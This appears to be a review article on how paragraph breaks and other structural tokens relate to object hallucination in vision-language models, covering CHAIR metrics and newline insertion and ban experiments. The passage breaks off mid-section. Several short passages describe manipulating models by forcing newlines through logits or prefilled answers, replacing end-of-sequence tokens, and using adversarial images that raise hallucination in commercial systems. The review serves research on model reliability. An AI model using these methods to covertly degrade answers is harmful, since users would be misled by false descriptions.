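# Adversarial formatting and special-token manipulation of vision-language models

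## Structural tokens and the measurement of hallucination

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, sometimes describe things that are not in the image. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Much of the research into their causes concerns weak image recognition or training data in which certain objects often appear together. A smaller body of work concerns structural tokens, the units of text that organise a model's input or output without describing anything, such as a paragraph break or the marker that ends an answer. In *Skip \n*, Han, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that six openly available models from 2023 were more likely to name absent objects after a paragraph break than before one. Other groups have manipulated the tokens that mark who is speaking, where the image is placed or where the answer ends.

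### How the model writes a description

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction as a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. The encoder divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers that summarises what the square contains. The network, or adapter, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. According to *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the LLaVA family, open models used in much of this research, has a simple projection as the adapter, while InstructBLIP, another open model from 2023, gathers the picture's content into a set of learned query vectors.

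In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), the encoder divides each 336-by-336-pixel image into 14-by-14-pixel squares, producing 24 rows of 24, or 576 image tokens. These tokens enter the sequence row by row from the upper left, followed by the text of the user's request. The language model processes them as a single sequence in which each token can attend only to those before it.

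The order of the image tokens also affects the model's answers. The same researchers pasted an object at different places in a picture and asked the model whether the object was there. The model answered correctly more often when the object was in the lower part of the picture, whose tokens are closest to the question. A second model, which received the rows in reverse order, did better with objects in the upper part.

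The model writes its answer one token at a time. At step *t* it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

p(y_t | image tokens, prompt tokens, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where y_1 to y_(t−1) are the tokens it has already written. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same answer. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The choice matters for hallucination: when Han and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B for detailed descriptions, 51.7% of them named at least one absent object under greedy decoding and 57.2% under sampling.

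The model chooses each word based partly on the words it has already written, so an early error can lead to others. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, using an older type of caption model that works the same way. They blocked the model from naming absent objects and compared its captions with the unblocked ones. After the first false object, the words that followed differed 47.3% of the time, and sometimes one false object led to another, such as an imaginary cat leading to an imaginary chair. Anyone who can insert a token into a partly written answer can exploit the same dependence.

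Attention lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens. For each earlier token *j*, the model computes a score s_j and turns the scores into weights, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k). It then uses these weights to average the information stored at the earlier positions. The model repeats this operation many times in parallel within each layer, with different scores each time. The weights are positive and sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If a line break received 0.4, all the other tokens, image and text, would share the remaining 0.6. Some punctuation marks and breaks receive weight out of proportion to their meaning, and researchers call them attention sinks.

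### Structural tokens and the places where they can enter

A structural token organises the text or the input and describes nothing. Four kinds matter here.

| Structural token | Function | Usual writer |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph break (\n\n) | separates blocks of text | the user or the model |
| End-of-sequence token | ends the answer | the model |
| Role marker | shows whether the user's or the model's turn begins | the application |
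| Image placeholder | marks where the image tokens stand in the prompt | the application |

The paragraph break is a layout element made of ordinary text, two newline characters in a row, which become one or two tokens depending on the vocabulary. The other three are control tokens, which have reserved numbers in the vocabulary. Before the model receives the conversation, the application arranges the role markers and the image placeholder in a fixed pattern called the chat template. Users normally never see these markers or the placeholder.

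The easiest place to insert a structural token is the prompt, since any user can type a paragraph break there. Inserting a control token is less simple, because the software between the user and the model determines whether typed text that looks like a role marker becomes the actual control token.

Inserting a token into partly written output requires control over decoding, which ordinary users of hosted chatbots don't have. The experimenter needs either a private copy of the model or a service that lets the caller write the beginning of the answer. Han and colleagues stopped the model mid-answer, appended a paragraph break and let the model continue. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) let the model finish, then replaced the end-of-sequence token so that it had to go on.

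In the third route, the attacker leaves the text alone and alters an image's pixels until the model's answer changes in the wanted direction. Wang and colleagues computed images that provoke attention sinks in the output. Computing them requires access to the internals of some model, but not those of the target. The images also raised hallucination in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, commercial systems whose internals the researchers could not access. The attacker need not be the user, since a user may upload an image that someone else has prepared.

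### What counts as a hallucination

For text-only language models, hallucination usually means a factual error. In image description, it means a statement that the image does not support. The statement may mention an absent object, give an attribute such as colour incorrectly, or misstate a relation, such as placing a man behind a car when he is in front of it. Omission is a separate failing. As Rohrbach and colleagues point out, a caption is a summary, and nobody expects it to list everything in the scene.

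Measured hallucination also depends on how the question is asked. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates false objects in open descriptions from false answers to direct questions such as "Is there a traffic light in this image?". It illustrates both errors with LLaVA-1.5's answers about a single photograph. Asked what was happening in the photograph, the model falsely described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car. It did not mention a traffic light, but when asked directly, it falsely said there was one. Across eleven models, the rankings on the two kinds of test had a correlation of only 0.2. Experiments with paragraph breaks use open descriptions, so a good score on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of how a model will do in them.

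### CHAIR

The standard measure for open descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled objects of 80 classes. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and maps them to the classes with a list of synonyms, so that "player" becomes *person*. Special rules keep "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

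The program then compares the result with the objects known to be in the picture, taken from annotators' outlines and from captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Each source has gaps. The outlines cover dining tables, for instance, while people also write "table" for a coffee table, and captions often omit plainly visible objects. With either source alone, CHAIR would count some objects that are in the picture as hallucinations.

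Two ratios follow:

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_i = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) suggests reading CHAIR_i as the probability that an object the model names is a hallucination. Take three captions, of which the first is Rohrbach and colleagues' own example and the other two are made up:

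| Caption | Objects mentioned | Of these, absent from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A puppy sleeps on a couch. | dog, couch | none |
| A bowl and a cup on a table, with a fork and a spoon. | bowl, cup, dining table, fork, spoon | fork, spoon |

Two of the three captions contain a false object, so CHAIR_s is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the ten mentions are false, so CHAIR_i is 30%. Had the third caption left out the spoon, CHAIR_i would fall to 2/9, or 22%, and CHAIR_s would stay where it is, because one false object in a caption counts as much as five. (Han and colleagues print the two formulas with their labels exchanged, but the values in their tables fit the original definitions.)

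CHAIR is still regularly used. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it on newer open models, counting only the first mention of each object, and found fewer false objects than in models from 2023. False objects made up 15.1% of those named by Gemma-4-E4B-it and 20.8% of those named by Qwen3VL-8B, compared with 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Han and colleagues reported a CHAIR_i of 15.4% for the same LLaVA model under greedy decoding, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

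### What CHAIR leaves out

The metric covers only 80 object classes, so it counts an invented bench as an error but not an invented lamp post or tree. It also doesn't count wrong attributes or relations, so a caption can call a blue bus red and still get a perfect score. To catch these errors, *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) adds a second test, in which GPT-4 checks positions, relations and attributes against the detailed annotations of another dataset, Visual Genome.

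Matching words without regard to context also produces false alarms. Kaul and colleagues note that "toilet seat" counts as a mention of a chair, and that describing a fruit display as "inviting" to shoppers counts as saying there are people in the picture. They estimate, by comparison with human judgement, that 91% of the hallucinations CHAIR reports are real, compared with 96% for their own method, which uses language models to interpret descriptions. Chen and colleagues excluded "orange" from their main results because it so often meant the colour.

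An error rate of 9% would do little harm if the errors were spread evenly over a description, but they may not be. Wang and colleagues observed that the model answers used for training tend to begin by describing the picture and end with summaries and associations. Mentions of hypothetical people, such as shoppers, are likely to come in those endings. If that conjecture is right, CHAIR overstates hallucination most in closing paragraphs.

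CHAIR also does not penalize uninformative answers. Kaul and colleagues note that a model would get a perfect score if it named one object correctly in the entire test and otherwise answered "A natural scene".

The most serious difficulty for experiments on structural tokens is output length, because hallucination rates can rise with it. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues saw no clear correlation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but their captions were only about nine words long. Li and colleagues later gave five vision-language models two requests with nearly the same meaning, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". LLaVA's answers to the second request were about 40% longer, and its CHAIR_s rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's answers were nearly three times as long, and its CHAIR_s rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP's answers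 were equally short both times, and it scored 3.7% and 3.4%. Those low scores probably reflect short answers rather than unusual truthfulness, since InstructBLIP-7B scored 48.4% when Han and colleagues asked it for detailed descriptions.

Part of this is arithmetic. If every mention had an independent 10% chance of being false, a caption with three objects would contain a false one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) and a caption with ten objects 65% of the time, although the model would be no less reliable per object. Arithmetic doesn't account for everything, however. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, raising the limit on the baseline model's answers from 64 to 512 tokens took CHAIR_s from 21.0% to 46.2%, and CHAIR_i doubled as well, from 6.2% to 12.9%. The additional mentions were false more often than the earlier ones. (They were also useful: the longer answers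 covered 80.3% of the objects in the pictures instead of 66.3%.)

Hallucinations cluster late in the text, strongly enough to be detected from position alone. Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses only how far into the caption an object first appears. Given one false and one real object at random, it ranks the false one as more suspect 79.7% of the time, averaged over six models. The best detector that uses the model's internal signals reaches 81.3%.

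Length itself probably does not cause hallucination. When Zheng and colleagues cropped pictures to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details, false objects appeared earlier in the answer. They attribute this to a pressure towards completeness, in which a model that has described every object it recognises but still has to continue adds objects that would plausibly be there. A paragraph break tends to come at that stage, after the main objects and before the additions, so a higher CHAIR score after the break could be due to the break itself, the text's position in the answer, or how little was left to describe.

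## Inserting a paragraph break into an image description

Han and colleagues let six models describe photographs freely and compared the text before a paragraph break with the text after it. This comparison can show that false objects tend to follow breaks. The researchers also forced breaks into descriptions at places they chose and checked whether the descriptions got worse. This second test comes closer to showing that breaks cause the false objects, because the researchers controlled where the breaks went.

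Han and colleagues suspect the break because a new paragraph often brings a new subject, and a model trained on such text may learn to change the subject after a break. If its description has been accurate so far, changing the subject may lead it away from what the picture shows. They call this tendency semantic shift bias. They assume the training text has this pattern and report no measurement of it. They presented the work at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

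### Descriptions with the models' own breaks

The six models were BakLLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, InstructBLIP-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Fuyu-8B, all from 2023. (The number before the "B" is the size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.) Han and colleagues drew 5,000 photographs at random from the validation part of MS-COCO and asked each model for a detailed description, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling. They then applied CHAIR separately to the text before the break and the text after it. Under greedy decoding they found the following, in per cent:

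| Model | CHAIR_s before | CHAIR_s after | CHAIR_i before | CHAIR_i after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.24 | 57.23 | 7.37 | 28.06 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.12 | 52.11 | 6.60 | 23.77 |
| BakLLaVA | 18.14 | 53.42 | 6.09 | 23.33 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 24.26 | 58.83 | 8.91 | 31.49 |
| Fuyu-8B | 17.36 | 58.22 | 6.84 | 29.23 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 48.12 | 55.88 | 14.47 | 29.45 |

All six models did worse after the break. CHAIR_s rose by 32 to 41 percentage points in five of them and by 8 in InstructBLIP. The rise in CHAIR_i matters more, because it can't come merely from longer text offering more chances for error. An object named after the break was two to just over four times as likely to be false as one named before it, depending on the model.

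Sampling showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller gaps. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, went from 29.98% before the break to 59.99% after it. The gaps were smaller because sampling made the opening of a description considerably less reliable and the rest only slightly less so.

### What the two columns measure

The labels in Han and colleagues' printed formula are swapped, which makes their tables easy to misread. By that formula, C_s (their symbol for CHAIR_s) would be the share of mentioned objects that are false. BakLLaVA's C_s for complete descriptions is 48.56%, so a reader relying on the formula would wrongly conclude that about half the objects it named were imaginary.

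C_s in the tables must be the share of captions, as in the original definition of CHAIR, and only the printed formula has the labels the wrong way round. A share of 5,000 captions can only be a multiple of 0.02%. All the C_s values for complete descriptions meet this condition, under both greedy decoding and sampling. BakLLaVA's 48.56%, for example, is exactly 2,428 captions. The C_i values don't meet it, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's 15.35% would be 767.5 captions. BakLLaVA therefore put at least one false object into about half of its descriptions, and 13% of the objects it named were false.

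The same check shows that the "before" and "after" rows must have different bases, which Han and colleagues do not mention. The "before" values are all whole counts out of 5,000, but several "after" values are not, including the 57.23% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The "after" row presumably covers only descriptions that contained a break. If so, it leaves out photographs whose descriptions never reached a second paragraph, while the "before" row includes them. Photographs that lead a model to write several paragraphs may also be harder for it to describe, so some of the gap could come from the choice of photographs.

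LLaVA-1.5-7B named objects that were not in the image in 2,587 of 5,000 descriptions generated with greedy decoding. In 1,062 of those descriptions, at least one such object appeared before the paragraph break. In the other 1,525 (59%), they appeared only after it.

InstructBLIP looks quite different. It named an absent object in 2,422 descriptions, and 2,406 of those had gone wrong before any break. Everything it wrote after breaks added only 16. The rates per object allow a further estimate. If *w* is the share of all object mentions that come after a break, then

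CHAIR_i (whole description) = (1 − w) × CHAIR_i (before) + w × CHAIR_i (after).

With InstructBLIP's values, 14.53 = (1 − w) × 14.47 + w × 29.45, so *w* is about 0.4%. For the other five models, it is between 38% and 47%. InstructBLIP apparently hardly ever started a second paragraph, and its "after" figures probably come from a few dozen descriptions (19 out of 34 would give 55.88%), so they are weak evidence about what follows a break. But InstructBLIP is the most informative model in the insertion experiment, because a forced break adds something it would rarely have written itself.

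### Forcing a break after the k-th full stop

To insert a break, Han and colleagues changed the model's scores at one point in the answer. The software computes each token's probability from such a raw score, or logit. Han and colleagues subtract a number λ from the logit of the newline token, n, and leave the others alone. The newline's probability becomes

p(n) = exp(L_n − λ) / (exp(L_n − λ) + Σ exp(L_j)),

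where the sum covers all other tokens. A very large positive λ makes a newline impossible, and a very large negative λ makes it practically certain. Suppose only two tokens were in play, a newline with a logit of 2 and the word "The" with a logit of 6. The newline would have a probability of about 2%. With λ = −10 its logit becomes 12 and its probability 99.8%.

The experimenters inserted a paragraph break after the model's k-th full stop, with k set to 1, 2 or 3. For example, the model might otherwise write, "A man rides a bicycle along a street. He wears a red helmet. A dog runs beside him." With k = 2, the break comes after the sentence about the helmet, and the model continues from there. It may still mention the dog, or it may turn to something else.

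Under greedy decoding this makes for a clean comparison in one respect. The description with the inserted break and the one without it are identical up to the chosen full stop. Whatever difference CHAIR then finds must come from the text after it. The results for three of the models, with CHAIR_s first and CHAIR_i after the slash, were:

| Model and decoding | No insertion | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
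|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy | 51.74 / 15.35 | 55.28 / 16.42 | 56.42 / 16.72 | 60.58 / 16.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, sampling | 57.16 / 18.47 | 60.60 / 19.90 | 62.48 / 20.46 | 65.96 / 20.71 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, greedy | 48.44 / 14.53 | 58.28 / 17.29 | 59.52 / 18.63 | 58.18 / 18.13 |
| InstructBLIP-7B, sampling | 56.66 / 17.81 | 63.76 / 19.80 | 65.74 / 20.81 | 65.76 / 20.69 |
| BakLLaVA, greedy | 48.56 / 13.00 | 47.42 / 12.64 | 49.36 / 13.23 | 54.54 / 13.83 |
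| BakLLaVA, sampling | 51.58 / 14.37 | 51.72 / 14.33 | 55.16 / 15.55 | 58.28 / 15.56 |

Forcing a paragraph break into a description usually made it worse. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B named an absent object in 442 more of its 5,000 descriptions when the break came after the third full stop than when no break was forced. For InstructBLIP, the increase was 492 descriptions when the break came after the first full stop.

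At k = 1 under greedy decoding, BakLLaVA's CHAIR_s improved slightly, falling from 48.56% to 47.42%, and its CHAIR_i also fell. Han and colleagues give no margins of error, but we can roughly estimate that two independent sets of 5,000 captions with a true rate near 50% would differ by up to about two percentage points by chance 19 times out of 20. BakLLaVA's small drop at k = 1 and small rise at k = 2 are both within that range, but its six-point rise at k = 3 is well outside it.

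A paragraph break alone doesn't make every model hallucinate. BakLLaVA still described the picture as accurately as before when it started a new paragraph after one sentence. One possible reason is that most of the scene is still undescribed at that point, so a model that changes the subject can describe something else in the photograph. After three sentences, less is left to describe. But that wouldn't explain why LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP were already worse at k = 1.

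Han and colleagues conclude that inserting the break later causes more hallucination, which holds for LLaVA-1.5-7B and BakLLaVA but not clearly for InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP's CHAIR_s under greedy decoding was highest at k = 2 and then fell by 1.3 points, and under sampling it was the same at k = 2 and k = 3. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the safest reading is that the break increased hallucination in InstructBLIP but its position made little difference.

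### How large the effect is

The increases in the insertion experiment are much smaller than the gap between text before and after a natural break, but the two are measured differently. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the largest increase was 9 points, and the gap was 36. The gap compares two parts of the descriptions, whereas the insertion experiment compares complete descriptions, including the sentences before the inserted break, which stay the same.

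Many descriptions contain a break even without an insertion. At least 2,665 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 5,000 greedy descriptions must have had one, since the 1,525 that went wrong only after the break can make up at most 57.23% of the descriptions with a break. BakLLaVA's figures imply at least 2,847. For these two models, the experiment therefore shows the effect of an earlier or additional break. Han and colleagues don't say whether the models also wrote their own breaks after the forced one.

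The InstructBLIP results come closest to comparing descriptions with and without a break. The model's CHAIR_s rose by about 10 points at each of the three positions, and the share of false objects among those it named rose from 14.5% to as much as 18.6%. This is the best published evidence that an inserted break can increase hallucination in a model that wouldn't have written one, though it comes from a single 2023 model and the effect is moderate.

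In LLaVA-1.5-7B the two measures rose less evenly. At k = 3, CHAIR_s rose by 17% relative to its starting value and CHAIR_i by 10%. CHAIR_s would be expected to rise faster if the descriptions had become longer and named more objects. Han and colleagues don't report the length of the descriptions with inserted breaks, so the table doesn't show whether the continuations were less accurate or just longer. They also didn't insert anything else, such as a connecting word, at the same places for comparison. Their experiment banning newlines altogether bears on both points, as do the rival explanations of the before-and-after gap.

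A smaller uncertainty is what counted as a break. Han and colleagues use \n and \n\n almost interchangeably, and they don't say whether a single newline, such as one between list items, also divided a description into "before" and "after". The code on their project page shows how they suppress newlines, but not how they insert them. It converts four newlines in a row into tokens and takes the ID of the last one, which works if every newline is its own token. Some vocabularies have separate tokens for runs of newlines, and with those the code could select the wrong token. Anyone repeating the experiment on such a model would have to adapt it.

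### Who could insert a break

Han and colleagues call the insertion "an effective attack mechanism" in their list of contributions, but in a footnote they say that, unlike traditional attacks, theirs "aims to better observe the impact" of the newline token. The footnote is the better description, because the researchers set out to learn what a paragraph break does to a model, and their experiment involves no victim or attacker's goal.

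Inserting a paragraph break would also be an odd choice of attack, because anyone who controls decoding can already replace the model's words with any others. The errors would be unpredictable too, since the break makes the model more likely to mention an object that isn't in the image but doesn't determine which one. At most, it might suit an operator who wanted to degrade a system's answers without leaving an obviously false instruction or sentence in the logs.

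A caller who can write the start of the answer could insert the break without access to the logits. The caller would let the model write two or three sentences, add a break, and send them back as the start of the answer for the model to continue. This would put the model in the same position as in the experiment. Here too, the caller could simply write a false sentence into the start of the answer, so an accident is the more realistic danger. For example, an application might start every answer with a short summary and a blank line, then have the model write the rest.

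Ordinary chatbot users can ask for several paragraphs, and many do so with no bad intention. The model then writes the breaks itself. Han and colleagues didn't test this request, but they found that adding "in one paragraph" to the prompt reduced hallucination under greedy decoding in every model except Fuyu-8B. Asking for more paragraphs may well increase hallucination, but it would probably also lead to longer answers, and a break that the user has asked for may not affect the model in the same way as one that interrupts it. The insertion experiment also doesn't show the effect of a break typed into the prompt, because that break comes before the whole answer.

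### GPT-4 and later models

Han and colleagues say in their conclusion that some models, such as GPT-4, do not have the problem. They give no figures for GPT-4 and don't say how many images they tried, or whether they managed to insert a paragraph break or only looked at the ones GPT-4 produced itself. The remark is a reason not to assume that all vision-language models react as the six did, but it is not enough evidence to show that GPT-4 was immune, and it doesn't explain what would have protected it.

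Model size may matter, and Han and colleagues leave open whether larger models overcome the bias. They did test two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. After a break, the 13-billion-parameter version did slightly better than the 7-billion one, with a CHAIR_s of 52.11% against 57.23%, but both did far worse after the break than before it. This small comparison doesn't rule out a bigger difference at much larger scales, or one that comes from better training data.

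A limited search found no replication of the insertion experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues later observed a related pattern, that hallucinated text generally follows attention sinks, but they exploited it with altered images rather than inserted breaks. The measured effect therefore applies to models from 2023. Repeating the experiment on a current open model would be fairly simple and would require labelled photographs, control over decoding and a count of full stops. A second set of descriptions with a neutral insertion at the same places would make the result much easier to interpret.

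## Does the break itself cause the false content?

Paragraph breaks probably cause some of the false objects that follow them, but most of those errors seem to have other causes. When Han and colleagues stopped five models from writing their usual breaks and compared descriptions of equal length, most of the late errors remained. The effect of a break is hard to isolate because, by the time one appears, the text has grown longer, the model has fewer objects left to describe, and earlier mistakes may already be influencing what it writes.

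### The semantic shift argument

Han and colleagues' explanation has four premises:

1. In the training text, the subject often changes at a paragraph break.
2. The model learns this regularity.
3. After a break, the model therefore turns to something it has not yet described.
4. The new content is less closely tied to the image, and so more often false.

False objects were more common after breaks, usually became more common when the researchers forced a break, and in most models became rarer when the researchers banned breaks. The researchers did not count subject changes in any training data or in the models' own descriptions, or measure how strongly the image influenced the words on either side of a break. All four premises are therefore assumptions that would explain the results if true.

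The inference from new content to false content needs the most support. In describing a street photograph, a model can move from a cyclist to the shop behind him without making a mistake. Training text doesn't become false at a paragraph break either. Han and colleagues reason that a model that departs from an accurate description will tend to become inaccurate, but that requires a further reason, such as the model recognising nothing else in the picture.

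### Whether models change the subject at a break

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, observed that LLaVA-1.5 regularly opens a description with "This image features" and begins later paragraphs with "In addition to". They think the model learned this pattern during fine-tuning, a late stage of training on sample instructions and answers, and that it may complete the pattern even when the picture contains nothing relevant to add.

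In an example from Zheng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B described the boats in a marina in its first paragraph. Its second paragraph began "In addition to the boats" and mentioned a few people, but the picture showed no people.

This supports the idea of a learned habit, but the words may matter more than the break. Once a model has written "In addition to the boats, there are", it has to name something else, whether or not it has started a new paragraph. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, note that a lead-in such as "the room also contains a" can elicit a false object. Zheng and colleagues added "There is also" to finished descriptions for the same purpose, without a paragraph break. They don't report how many of the objects the model then named were false, so their results can't be compared with those from a forced break.

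Research on text-only models gives some idea of what happens inside a model at a break. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They took the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at single tokens near the break, copied them into an otherwise empty prompt, and let the model continue from there. They scored how closely the new text resembled the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity averaged 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 for the break itself and 0.65 for tokens after it.

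The next subject became detectable mainly at the break. But the researchers had chosen the topics in advance, and the subject would have changed anyway. When they tested whether the break itself makes the model plan the next paragraph, they found that it does in some cases but not generally.

A model may also continue as before after a break. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) examines text-only models that work through problems in steps, and sorts what they write after a double newline into three types: continuing the current line of reasoning, going back to check it, and deriving something new. This is only a hint, because working through a problem is a different task from describing a photograph, but it suggests that a model can change direction at a break and often continues in the same direction instead.

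### Whether the new content is less tied to the image

One way to measure the image's influence is to run a model twice on the same text, with and without the image, and compare the probabilities it gives the next token. *NoLan* (2026) reports such a comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of token y in the two runs and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the image makes no difference, D is zero. On average, D fell from 1.36 at the first token of the answer to 0.42 at the thirteenth, with ups and downs in between.

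So the image's influence was already weakening in the first sentence, where a paragraph break would be very unusual. The published values stop at the thirteenth token, so they can't show whether a break weakens that influence further.

Sun and colleagues compared token probabilities with and without the image throughout LLaVA-1.5-7B's description of one photograph. Many tokens had almost the same probability either way. Within a sentence, the first words depended on the image more than the later ones did. One photograph is too little evidence to show that this pattern holds in general. If it does, the opening words of a new paragraph should depend on the image more than the words just before the break, which would count against the semantic shift argument.

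False objects can also depend on the picture. Zheng and colleagues gave three models from 2023 five different prompts for each photograph and checked which false objects recurred. Objects that appeared in only one of the five answers made up about 30% of the total, but this total counts an object once for every answer it appeared in, which somewhat overstates the repetition. If each object counts once, roughly half to two-thirds of the false objects appeared in a single answer. The rest recurred in answers with different wording.

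Li, Zhou and colleagues, who tested the LLaVA, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL families, offer a likely reason. In their example, a model describing a picture with a remote control in it gave higher scores to an absent television and laptop than to objects that rarely appear with remote controls. The television would be a false detail, but one prompted by the picture's content. A description can therefore become unreliable while staying close to the scene and without changing the subject.

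### Errors gather late in a description

Researchers proposed text position as an explanation for hallucination before they proposed paragraph breaks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) treats an object's position in the text as one of three factors in hallucination, along with the model's uncertainty and how often objects appear together.

Sun and colleagues tested it on M-HalDetect, 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote and people marked as accurate, inaccurate, subjective analysis or unclear. The inaccurate passages were mostly in the later parts. Han and colleagues' figures imply that InstructBLIP hardly ever begins a second paragraph. Sun and colleagues don't mention whether the descriptions in M-HalDetect have the same form, but if they do, the errors were mostly in the later parts even though there were almost no paragraph breaks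 to cause them.

Newer models show the same pattern. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, had eight open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, describe 500 photographs from MS-COCO. In all eight, false objects appeared later than real ones in the same description, by 4.8 to 21.8% of its length. Yang and colleagues connect this with a smooth decline in the models' attention to the image as the text grows. They didn't separate descriptions with breaks from those without, so breaks may still have contributed.

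Some late errors result from earlier ones. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), Peng, Yang and colleagues removed false objects from the second sentence of descriptions and let the model continue. The following sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones. Removing false objects from the third sentence had a similar effect. The paper's tests include LLaVA-1.5-7B.

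However, this can't be the main reason for the jump after a break in Han and colleagues' data. In most of the LLaVA-1.5-7B descriptions that contained a false object, CHAIR found none before the break. An earlier mistake could have contributed to these only if CHAIR missed it, for instance because it involved a colour or an object outside the 80 classes.

### Running out of things to describe

Zheng and colleagues looked for a cause behind the effect of position. They gave each object a relative position score,

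score = position of the object in the answer / length of the answer,

so that an object at token 80 of a 100-token description scores 0.8. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, false objects tended to have higher scores. Given one false and one real object at random, the score alone ranked the false one as more suspect about 71% of the time.

As described earlier, false objects appeared sooner when the photographs were cropped or when the prompt included true sentences about them. The cropping test used only 50 photographs because people had to relabel the objects in the cropped pictures. In the prompt test, the effect was stronger with two true sentences than with one. Every prompt had four sentences, so prompt length is unlikely to have caused the difference.

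Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of things it can recognise, partly because it avoids repeating what the prompt or its own answer has already mentioned. Their tests are better evidence about causes than a comparison of early and late text, because the researchers deliberately changed how many objects there were to describe.

However, the tests don't rule out an effect of the break. Zheng and colleagues don't report where the paragraph breaks fell, and a model with less to describe may also begin its second paragraph sooner.

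The two explanations are compatible. A break may lead the model to describe something new, and a shortage of recognisable objects may make that new content false. This would fit the BakLLaVA result, in which a forced break did harm after the third sentence but not after the first. An easy test would be to insert a break after the same sentence in descriptions of crowded and nearly empty photographs. If the combined explanation is right, the break should do more harm in descriptions of the nearly empty ones.

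### Banning the newline

Han and colleagues' removal experiment prevents the model from writing a newline at any point. They again subtract λ from the newline's score, as in the insertion experiment, but here they set λ to infinity. The newline's probability p(n) becomes zero, and every other token's probability rises in proportion:

p̂(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(n)).

Suppose that after a full stop, the newline has a probability of 60%, the end-of-sequence token 25% and the word "The" 15%. Banning the newline raises the end-of-sequence token to 62.5% and "The" to 37.5%. Greedy decoding then picks the end-of-sequence token, so the description ends where a second paragraph would have begun.

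A ban on newlines can therefore make descriptions shorter, and shorter descriptions contain fewer false objects whatever their layout. Han and colleagues corrected for this by cutting the ends off the original descriptions until they were as long as the ones without newlines. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_s came out as follows, in per cent:

| Decoding | Original | Original cut to equal length | Newlines banned |
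|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.74 | 45.04 | 38.62 |
| Sampling | 57.16 | 49.40 | 47.70 |

Under greedy decoding, the ban lowered CHAIR_s by 13.1 points. Shortening the original descriptions, while keeping any breaks in the remaining text, lowered it by 6.7 points. About half of the improvement therefore came from the shorter length, and the break might explain the other 6.4 points.

Under sampling, the ban lowered CHAIR_s by 9.5 points, and cutting alone lowered it by 7.8. The remaining 1.7 points could be a chance difference between two sets of 5,000 descriptions. But the remainder under sampling was 2.9 to 5.1 points in BakLLaVA, MiniGPT-v2, Fuyu-8B and the larger LLaVA-1.5, so the effect isn't confined to greedy decoding.

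For comparing all six models, CHAIR_i is again the better measure. Under greedy decoding it was, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Original cut to equal length | Newlines banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13.00 | 11.93 | 10.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.35 | 13.24 | 11.35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.08 | 11.49 | 9.61 |
| Fuyu-8B | 17.27 | 13.10 | 10.60 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.50 | 12.41 | 11.38 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.53 | 14.49 | 14.50 |

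In every model except InstructBLIP, descriptions without newlines named objects more reliably than original descriptions of the same length. The share of the improvement that came from length ranged from 40% in BakLLaVA to 87% in MiniGPT-v2.

### How many late errors remain without a break

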